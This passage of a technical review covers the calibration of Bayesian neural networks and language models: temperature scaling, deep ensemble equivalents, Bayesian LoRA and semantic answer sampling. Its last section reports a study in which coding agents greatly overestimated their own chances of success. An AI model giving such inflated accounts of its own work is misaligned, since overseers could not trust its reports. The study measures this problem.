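Here yᵢ is the true class of test input xᵢ, and τ* is the temperature that gives the best log-likelihood on other data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no validation set, and holding out training images to make one would make the networks slightly worse. Ashukha and colleagues therefore split the test set randomly in half, score each half with the temperature fitted on the other, and average the results over five such splits.

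The correction removed much of the apparent advantage of Bayesian methods. On CIFAR-10, a single ordinary network came close to dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation for every architecture except VGG16, an older convolutional design. These are the calibrated log losses with ten samples, where lower is better:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
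| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.224 | – | 0.119 |
| Variational inference | 0.184 | 0.144 | 0.127 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.201 | 0.153 | 0.122 |
| SWAG | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.105 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.148 | 0.112 | 0.095 |

Variational inference was much better calibrated than a single network on VGG16, slightly better on ResNet-110 and no better on the Wide ResNet. The deep ensemble was the best calibrated on all three.

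Data augmentation at prediction time is an even clearer example of a ranking that depends on τ. Each network in an ensemble receives a differently cropped or flipped copy of the image. On ImageNet, this made the uncorrected log-likelihood of deep ensembles worse because the random crops were severe enough to disrupt the ensemble's confidence level. Milder crops avoided the problem. After temperature scaling, augmentation lowered the log loss of a 50-network ensemble from 0.788 to 0.739, and the error rate fell from 20.6% to 19.4%. With only five networks, it raised even the calibrated log loss, from 0.823 to 0.855, so the ranking also depended on the number of samples.

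The calibrated log-likelihood deliberately ignores any miscalibration that a single τ can remove, so it doesn't show whether a model needs correcting. Reporting the uncorrected log-likelihood as well solves this problem. In the example above, the correction lowers model A's log loss by 0.367 and leaves model B's unchanged, which shows how much each model needed it. The calibrated version is also largely a measure of accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy in these experiments was above 0.95, compared with above 0.86 for the uncorrected version.

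### How many separately trained networks is a method worth?

A difference of 0.02 in log loss means little to most readers, and its importance varies between datasets. Ashukha and colleagues therefore convert each result into the size of the deep ensemble that would match it. For a method m that averages k samples, the deep ensemble equivalent is

DEE(m, k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which CLL(deep ensemble of l networks) ≥ CLL(m, k),

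where CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood. Fractions come from drawing straight lines between whole numbers of networks. Suppose an ensemble of three networks has a log-likelihood of −0.850 and one of four has −0.830. A method that reaches −0.842 is 40% of the way from the first to the second, so it is worth 3.4 networks.

Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 networks for each combination of architecture and CIFAR dataset, and 50 for ImageNet. The table gives the equivalents for 100 samples, or 50 on ImageNet. Snapshot ensembles train in several cycles, each restarting with large steps, and save one network at the end of each cycle. Fast geometric ensembles also save networks during training but use short cycles that stay near one solution. The cyclical sampler is a stochastic-gradient Markov chain with restarts.

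| Method | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 33.8 | 26.8 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical sampler | 10.5 | 28.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 | – |
| Fast geometric ensemble | 5.8 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 | – |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
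| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | – |
| Laplace approximation | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

One hundred dropout passes were equivalent to an ensemble of at most 1.5 independently trained networks. More passes would hardly help, because five passes were already equivalent to 1.3 networks for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. Dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation draw samples from around one trained solution. Snapshot ensembles and the cyclical sampler can reach several solutions, and their samples make more varied mistakes.

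One weakness of the scale is that it depends on how well the reference networks were trained. The snapshot ensemble matched 100 separate Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with only about 70 samples, and Ashukha and colleagues suspect that their reference networks needed longer training. The scale also exaggerates small differences at its high end. On ImageNet, going from 10 networks to 50 lowers the log loss only from 0.805 to 0.788, so a tiny improvement in that range can be equivalent to adding dozens of networks.

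A deep ensemble equivalent also does not measure the computation needed for training. On the CIFAR datasets, the methods that save several networks from one run typically needed between a fifth and half as many training epochs as a deep ensemble of the same quality. But they had to store and run more networks, so predictions took up to 25 times as much computation.

Augmentation at prediction time is a strong competitor to the Bayesian methods. A single ResNet-50 that averaged its predictions over 50 augmented copies of each ImageNet image had a calibrated log loss of 0.805, the same as an ensemble of ten networks without augmentation. With the same augmentation, variational inference also scored 0.805 and the Laplace approximation scored 0.809, so sampling weights around a single solution did not improve on augmentation alone. A comparison that augments test images for the Bayesian network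 but not for the baseline could easily make this improvement look like an effect of the posterior.

Tuning can also affect how methods compare. On CIFAR-10, the best noise width for the Laplace approximation, on the study's scale, was 0.022 for the Wide ResNet and 0.213 for ResNet-110, so a single default would have handicapped at least one of them. The cyclical sampler did much better with three noisy epochs per cycle than with the ten its inventors had used on CIFAR-10. Ashukha and colleagues otherwise kept to published settings where they could, and they attribute the poor results of snapshot ensembles on ImageNet to unsuitable settings.

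### Finding mistakes and declining to predict

Many papers evaluate uncertainty estimates by how well low confidence identifies a model's mistakes. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mistake has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting as half. Ashukha and colleagues point out that this score isn't comparable between models, because each model makes different mistakes.

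AUROC for error detection can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose model A classifies 100 images. It is right on 80 with confidence 0.9, wrong on 10 with confidence 0.9 and wrong on 10 with confidence 0.5. Its AUROC is 0.75. Model B is identical except that it gets the last 10 images right, with confidence 0.9. B is more accurate and better calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because its remaining mistakes have the same confidence as its correct predictions.

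A fairer method is to reject the same share of each model's predictions, starting with the least confident, and measure accuracy on the rest. If 10 images are rejected for each model, A is right on 80 of the remaining 90, or 89%, and B on an expected 81, or 90%. Plotting accuracy against the share rejected gives an accuracy-rejection curve for each model, and the area under it summarises the model's performance in one number. Temperature scaling affects this score much less than results at a fixed confidence threshold.

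The *probly* benchmark uses this area to compare uncertainty methods on ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet, averaged over three runs. The single ordinary network was highly competitive. Some of the methods that beat it produce a distribution over class probabilities, and others produce a set of possible class probabilities (a credal set), so how a method represents uncertainty seemed to matter less than how its underlying ensemble was built. Two evidential methods, in which a single network directly outputs a distribution over class probabilities, consistently did worse than the ordinary network.

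The ranking changed when the task was to detect images unlike anything in ImageNet, such as photographs of textures. Deep ensembles and CreRL, a credal method, clearly beat the single network, while the evidential methods were again among the worst. Here the AUROC is a fair score, because every model must separate the same two groups of images. The benchmark's third task, whose datasets include CIFAR-10, is active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which images people label next.

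None of these tasks measures calibration. Squaring every confidence would make a calibrated model miscalibrated, but it wouldn't change the order of the model's predictions, so the accuracy-rejection curve would stay the same. The strong result for the single network therefore shows that its confidences rank predictions well, but not that 90% of its predictions at confidence 0.9 are right.

### Full-rank and low-rank variational networks

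Two networks with the same architecture can also differ in the form of their approximate posterior. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, compare ordinary variational networks with a version that has far fewer parameters. The ordinary, full-rank network learns a separate mean and spread for every entry of each m × n weight matrix W. The low-rank network instead learns distributions over two thin matrices and multiplies them:

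W = ABᵀ, where A is m × r and B is n × r.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and rank 15, this reduces the number of uncertain quantities from 1,000,000 to 30,000. It also makes the weights vary together, because every entry in a row of W depends on the same row of A. The full-rank network treats all its weights as independent.

Across several architectures and types of data, Toure and Stephens report that the low-rank version often improved calibration over full-rank variational inference, but not always, so the improvement still has to be checked on each new dataset. Its predictions were competitive with those of a five-network ensemble that had up to 33 times as many parameters, although deep ensembles could still have a better log-likelihood on familiar data.

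### Rankings with small training sets

Two studies from April 2026 measured how much the ranking of methods depends on the particular training data. Both mainly cover regression and use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with the observed value. Like the Brier score, CRPS rewards both calibration and sharpness, and lower scores are better.

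In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on one artificial and four real datasets: a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, SWAG, variational inference and conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out data. For each training size from 30 to 500 examples, they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method on each set and scored the trained models on a fixed test set.

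They then fitted a statistical model to the 50 scores per method. It gives each method its own true mean and its own amount of variation, and it allows for some training sets being harder for every method. From this model they calculated the probability that dropout truly has a better mean score than the deep ensemble:

| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
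| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Resistance of yachts | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

If a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05 counts as a clear result, dropout won 11 of these 22 comparisons, the ensemble won 4, and 7 were inconclusive. The inconclusive results include every comparison on concrete, where the last probability is 0.945 before rounding. On both the artificial and energy datasets, each method clearly won some comparisons. Neither the dataset nor the training size alone predicted the winner.

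The method that is better on average may also not score better in a single run. On the artificial data with 50 examples, dropout's mean score was better by about 0.015, and the 50 repetitions left no real doubt that it was better on average. But single-run scores had standard deviations of 0.015 for dropout and 0.017 for the ensemble. Zhan and colleagues calculated that a new experiment with one run of each would put dropout ahead only 72% of the time. Averaging five runs of each would raise this to about 90%.

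They recommend reporting a stable score such as CRPS together with the probability that one method is better, and calculating the smallest difference that a new experiment could reliably detect. They also advise checking more than one dataset before concluding that one method is best.

These results don't show that dropout is generally better than an ensemble. On the artificial data, intervals meant to contain 90% of the values contained only 56% to 60% for the ensembles, and they contained almost none for single networks at most training sizes. Networks trained for 500 epochs on 50 examples are likely to overfit, and stopping earlier might change how the methods rank. The instability is the more believable finding, at least for small networks and small datasets.

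### Benchmarks with a single training run

In the second study, *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same group measured how far one run can be from the average of many, using four methods, six regression datasets and training sizes from 10 to 2,000, again with 50 repetitions. Dropout runs agreed better as the training set grew, as expected, but for single networks and deep ensembles the disagreement peaked at intermediate sizes on several real datasets.

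On the robot-arm data with 500 examples, a single network's score typically differed from its 50-run mean by 40%, and only 14% of runs came within 10% of that mean. For a deep ensemble, the typical error was 29%. Dropout's typical error on this dataset was largest with 10 examples, but still below 10%. The paper reports a larger error of 94% for a single network on bicycle rentals in Seoul, but its own table of means and standard deviations implies about 51%.

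The likely cause is the way these networks learn to predict their own noise. Their loss for a predicted mean μ and variance σ² is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²),

and its gradient with respect to μ is −(y − μ)/σ². A network that predicts a large variance early in training receives only a weak signal to correct its mean, so the large variance continues to look justified. Some runs get stuck like this and others don't. A modified loss that divides by σ instead of σ² made the variation between runs shrink steadily on all three datasets where Zhan and colleagues tried it. Choosing the best of ten restarts or training four times as long did not.

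They also report that the variance between runs predicts the error of a single run, with rank correlations above 0.96 on every real dataset. This is nearly true by definition, because the typical relative error of one run is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The resulting advice to run extra repetitions where the first few disagree is still sound.

Classification results are more reassuring. On four two-class datasets, the variation in the Brier score fell steadily with more training data for every method. Single runs were still off by an average of 14% to 18% in the most variable quarter of the settings and 6% to 8% in the rest. Many published differences between methods are smaller than these errors.

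Each repetition in both studies used a new training set and a new random start. On a standard benchmark with fixed training images, runs should differ less. On CIFAR-10, the log losses of Ashukha and colleagues' ten-sample deep ensembles varied by only 0.001 to 0.003, much less than their lead over single networks. Detecting smaller differences still takes several runs. If each method's ECE has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, the difference between two methods with five runs each has a 95% interval of about ±0.4 points.

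### What to hold fixed and what to report

A comparison of calibration between sampling methods should meet these conditions:

- Use the same architecture, training data and augmentation for every method, including augmentation at prediction time. Altered copies of the image made one ResNet-50 as good as an ensemble of ten.
- State the number of weight samples and of separately trained networks. One hundred dropout passes were worth no more than one and a half networks.
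- Give every method a similar tuning budget and report it. The best noise level for the Laplace approximation differed about tenfold between two networks on the same dataset.
- Report scores before and after fitting τ on separate data. LeNet had the lowest ECE of five networks before this correction and the second highest after it.
- Report accuracy, the signed gap and a proper score next to ECE. The BiT network with the better ECE was the more expensive one to use.
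- Give the number of bins and test images, and repeat the ranking with another number of bins. This choice alone reversed the relation between ECE and accuracy.
- Test more than one dataset and architecture. With 50 training examples, dropout clearly beat the deep ensemble on the robot-arm data and clearly lost to it on the yacht data.
- Train each method several times, and report the spread and an interval for the difference. With one run each, the better method came out ahead only 72% of the time in the example with 50 training examples.

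## Calibration of language models when weights or answers are sampled

Researchers use the word "sampling" for two ways of getting a confidence from a language model. The first, described so far, averages the answer probabilities over several sets of weights. The second uses a single set of weights, has the model answer the same question several times, and takes the share of answers that agree as the confidence.

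### One question and ten draws

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks each token at random according to its predicted probability. The same weights can therefore produce different answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" If ten runs produce Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once, the confidence by agreement is 0.7 for Canberra. This estimates the total probability of answers meaning Canberra under these particular weights, and sampling more answers only makes the estimate more precise.

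Suppose instead that someone draws ten sets of weights. Five give Canberra a probability of 0.95 and five give it 0.45, so the averaged prediction is also 0.7. This number estimates the Bayesian average over plausible weights. Ten answers sampled using just one of the 0.95 sets would almost all be Canberra, and they would not show that other plausible weights give it a much lower probability.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, object to output sampling for this reason. Their objection is to what agreement between sampled answers measures. That agreement can still be well calibrated without containing any information about the weights, because one set of weights can give probabilities that match its accuracy.

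When a language model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the softmax already gives the probability of each letter, so there is no reason to estimate it by sampling answers. Answer sampling is therefore used for free-form answers. Studies of weight sampling mostly use multiple-choice tests.

### Bayesian low-rank fine-tuning

Approximating a posterior over billions of weights is impractical, so researchers usually apply Bayesian methods only to the few weights that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each pre-trained matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin ones:

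W = W₀ + BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. A posterior is also most useful in fine-tuning, because a few hundred or thousand examples leave the added weights uncertain, and ordinary fine-tuning on so little data tends to make models overconfident.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied the Laplace approximation to these weights:

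1. Fine-tune A and B in the ordinary way.
2. Estimate the curvature of the loss for the roughly 6 million added weights, approximating it layer by layer with products of smaller matrices.
3. Choose the width of the prior, using either the training data alone or the log loss on held-out questions.
4. For each new question, linearise the model, draw logits for the possible answers and average the resulting probabilities.

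They tested Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights, on Winogrande (choosing which of two options fits a blank), ARC and OpenBookQA (school science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). In one experiment they held out a fifth of the training questions to fit τ and the prior. These are the ECEs in percent:

| Method | Winogrande, small | Winogrande, medium | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
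|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.8 | 24.9 | 8.9 | 26.1 | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, T = 10 | 29.5 | 23.5 | 8.8 | 25.6 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.8 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| Laplace, all added weights | 7.8 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Accuracy ranged from 65% to 86% across the datasets and differed by at most two percentage points between ordinary fine-tuning and the Laplace version. Averaged over the six datasets, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 18% to about 6% and the Laplace version lowered it to about 5%, so fitting a single number achieved most of the improvement. Temperature scaling had the lower ECE on ARC-Challenge, but that test had only about 300 questions, and a perfectly calibrated model could easily have an ECE of 5% by chance on so few.

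The argument for using the Laplace version is stronger when no questions can be held out to fit τ. In an experiment without held-out questions, it lowered the ECE on the small Winogrande set from 31.2% to 2.1%, while an ensemble of three separately fine-tuned adapters (the added matrices A and B) lowered it only to 24.7%.

### Learning the spread during fine-tuning

*BLoB* (2024) describes a variational version. It gives every entry of A a normal distribution and treats B as ordinary weights:

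1. Start B at zero, so that the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.
2. At each training step, draw a random A and compute the loss on a small batch of questions. Random sign flips give each question in the batch different noise.
3. Adjust B, and the means and standard deviations of A, to lower the loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior.
4. To make a prediction, draw T versions of A and average the answer probabilities.

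The tests used the same model and the same six datasets. Averaging the published figures over the datasets gives:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7% | 18.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, T = 10 | 78.3% | 17.3% |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 77.3% | 19.3% |
| BLoB, mean weights only | 78.7% | 12.1% |
| BLoB, T = 5 | 76.6% | 6.3% |
| BLoB, T = 10 | 77.6% | 5.1% |

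Almost half of the improvement came from the changed training, since even the mean weights were better calibrated than an ordinary adapter. Averaging ten samples reduced calibration error by another seven points and lowered accuracy by about one point. The ensemble did badly partly because it averaged logits, which tends to keep confidence higher than averaging probabilities does. The comparison with the Laplace version is also questionable, because *BLoB* reports an ECE of 33.3% for it on ARC-Easy, where Yang and colleagues had measured 5.4%.

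Shi and colleagues avoid the extra training by adding normally distributed noise to A in a finished adapter. They search for the largest noise level that changes the log loss on training examples by no more than 0.3%. On Llama 3.1 8B with T = 10, this typically lowered ECE by about a quarter when they started from an ordinary adapter, for example from 9.8% to 7.2% on OpenBookQA. It lowered ECE by about half when they started from BLoB's mean weights. The 0.3% tolerance determines how widely the weights spread but doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, so users have to choose it much as they would choose a dropout rate.

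Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to improve accuracy or use fewer resources. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) changes the optimiser and reports 1.3% higher accuracy and 5.4% lower calibration error than ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 3B. Its calibration is comparable to that of other Bayesian versions. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested models with 7 to 30 billion weights and report 84% lower ECE in the best case, using about 1.2 times the training compute. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) reports matching the calibration of other Bayesian methods with a fraction of their parameters.

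### A comparison on Qwen3

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared most of these approaches on Qwen3, a newer family of open models, with T = 10 and four training runs per method. They included their own variational method, ScalaBL, which draws only eight random numbers for each adapted matrix. These are results for the model with 8 billion weights. The middle columns give the ECE after training on Winogrande sets of three sizes:

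| Method | Accuracy, 640 examples | ECE, 160 examples | ECE, 640 examples | ECE, 10,234 examples | ECE, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 26.4% | 22.7% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 76.0% | 13.2% | 12.6% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.9% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 76.0% | 25.2% | 19.8% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| Laplace | 76.0% | 17.7% | 18.9% | 2.3% | 7.1% |
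| BLoB | 77.1% | 12.6% | 10.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| ScalaBL | 76.1% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Noise added after training | 76.1% | 23.1% | 19.9% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

With 10,234 examples, even ordinary fine-tuning had an ECE of only 5.3%, so the Bayesian methods had little left to improve. With 640 examples, BLoB had the lowest ECE and Brier score, but temperature scaling had a lower log loss (0.583 against 0.613). An ensemble of ten adapters fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model helped much less than ensembles usually do for image networks, as Seligmann and colleagues also found for text.

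Temperature scaling may work better than the Winogrande results suggest. With the largest training set, it gave slightly worse ECE and log loss than no correction, even though Samplawski and colleagues had more than 30,000 validation questions for fitting τ. A single parameter can hardly overfit that many questions, so the validation questions probably differed from the test questions. Samplawski and colleagues still conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier will probably find it simpler to collect a validation set and fit τ. In their experiments, Bayesian fine-tuning helped most when the pre-trained model had little relevant knowledge and training examples were scarce.

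A low ECE can be misleading, as it was for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion weights. After training on 640 Winogrande examples, BLoB had an ECE of 1.6% and ordinary fine-tuning had 40.1%. But BLoB answered only 50.1% of these two-option questions correctly, which is about chance, while ordinary fine-tuning answered 57.4% correctly.

Weight sampling isn't clearly better than temperature scaling under dataset shift either. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on university and professional subjects. On computer science, ECE was 22.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, 16.4% with temperature scaling and 14.5% with the Laplace version. On law, the figures were 28.4%, 22.7% and 23.9%.

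### Grouping answers by meaning

Free-form answers must be grouped by meaning before they are counted, because a model can express one answer in many ways. If seven of ten sampled answers mean Canberra, four might be just "Canberra", two "It's Canberra" and one a full sentence. Counting identical strings would give a confidence of 0.4 instead of 0.7.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use this procedure:

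1. Put the question to the model after five examples of questions with answers, and draw 50 answers.
2. Reduce each answer to a short standard form. For most mathematics problems, a program extracts the final result. For other questions, a second language model extracts the answers and groups those with the same meaning.
3. Take the largest group as the prediction, and its share of the 50 answers as the confidence.
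4. Compare confidence with accuracy over all the questions in a dataset, using smooth ECE.

The answers are sampled at a decoding temperature of 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. For one-token answers, changing the decoding temperature has the same effect on the expected shares as changing τ in temperature scaling, so lower values raise the share of the leading answer. Near 0, all the sampled answers to a question are the same, so every confidence is 1 and the ECE equals the error rate. A model calibrated at 1 is therefore overconfident at the lower temperatures that many applications use. For longer answers, the change applies at every token, so its effect on the groups is harder to predict.

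Sampling too few answers also inflates confidence. With only one sample, the confidence is always 100%. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, the more common one makes up on average 62% of ten samples and 56% of 50. If the model is calibrated, however, its prediction is right at most half the time on such questions. The confidence for a single question is also noisy. If the model gives an answer with probability 0.7, the standard error of that answer's share is about 14 percentage points with ten samples and 6 with 50.

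### Base models and post-training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, using two datasets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. This held even for models with under a billion weights, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

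Their explanation starts from the log loss that pre-training minimises. Suppose a model gives its leading answer 70% probability on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of that answer would reduce the loss, and because this improvement is easy, training should already have made it. They prove that confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce the loss. They only conjecture that pre-training finds these adjustments, and the conjecture requires the distribution of the model's answers to be predictable from the question alone.

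Researchers trained small adapters to predict the distribution of a language model's own answers to school mathematics problems. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

Reasoning step by step before answering breaks this condition, because the final answer depends on steps the model has not yet written. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Ensembles are underconfident for a similar reason. If 60% of the attempts reach the right answer and the rest give various wrong answers, the most common answer is almost always right but has a confidence of only 0.6.

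Models further trained to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. The type of training seems to matter. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers with the usual log loss were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much worse calibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, though the result agrees with their theory.

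Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect because rewarding correct answers favours giving the likeliest answer every time. If one answer is right with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, always giving the likelier one earns an average reward of 0.6. Giving each in proportion to its probability earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Training therefore pushes the model towards always giving an answer that is right 60% of the time. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes adding a second reward to make agreement among sampled answers track their correctness.

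### Judging free-form answers

Scoring free-form answers requires a judge of correctness, and the judge's mistakes affect the calibration score. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8. If the judge rejects 5% of the correct answers and accepts 2% of the wrong ones, measured accuracy is 76.4%. The calibrated model then looks overconfident by 3.6 points, and adding more questions does not reduce this error.

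Judges also affect the confidence itself when they decide which answers agree. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* allows exact matching or a threshold on shared words for short factual answers, and a language model for answers whose phrasing varies. Exact matching lowers confidence by separating answers that mean the same thing, while a lenient judge raises it by grouping answers that differ in meaning. A study should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand and repeat the scoring with another judge.

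### Agents forecasting their own success

Long tasks make the scoring problem worse because each one gives only a single right-or-wrong outcome. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models current in early 2026 on 100 programming tasks that could each take about 15 minutes. Tests determined whether the finished code worked, so no judge was needed. A second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success before, during or after the work. The agent writes this probability out as a number, so it comes from neither weight sampling nor agreement among sampled answers.

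| Model | Success rate | Mean forecast after the work | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 35% | 42% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 77% | 66% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 38% | 37% | 24% |

The overconfidence is far too large to be chance, since the 95% interval for a success rate of 35% on 100 tasks is about ±9 points. Finer comparisons are much less certain. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.62 (interval 0.50 to 0.75) before the work and 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) after it. The forecasts made before the work had the higher AUROC for all three models, which is suggestive, but no single difference was significant.

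Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by almost the same amount on successes and failures, so it mostly shifted its overall confidence. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple recalibration of the ordinary forecasts did better, with an ECE of 1%. That is suspiciously low, because a perfectly calibrated agent would have an average ECE of about 4% on 100 tasks even if all its forecasts fell into one bin. They probably fitted and scored the correction on the same tasks.

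Forecasts made during the work show that ECE can improve without the forecasts becoming more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's mean forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point, and its ECE fell from 31% to 19%. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The forecasts moved closer to the 27% success rate but became worse at separating successes from failures.

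Answer agreement is hard to apply to such tasks. Ten attempts would take ten times as much compute, and ten programs can differ in every line yet behave the same, so grouping them would require running them. Testing on more tasks also takes a lot of agent time. Measuring a success rate of 35% to within three percentage points takes about 970 tasks, or up to 240 hours per model at 15 minutes each.
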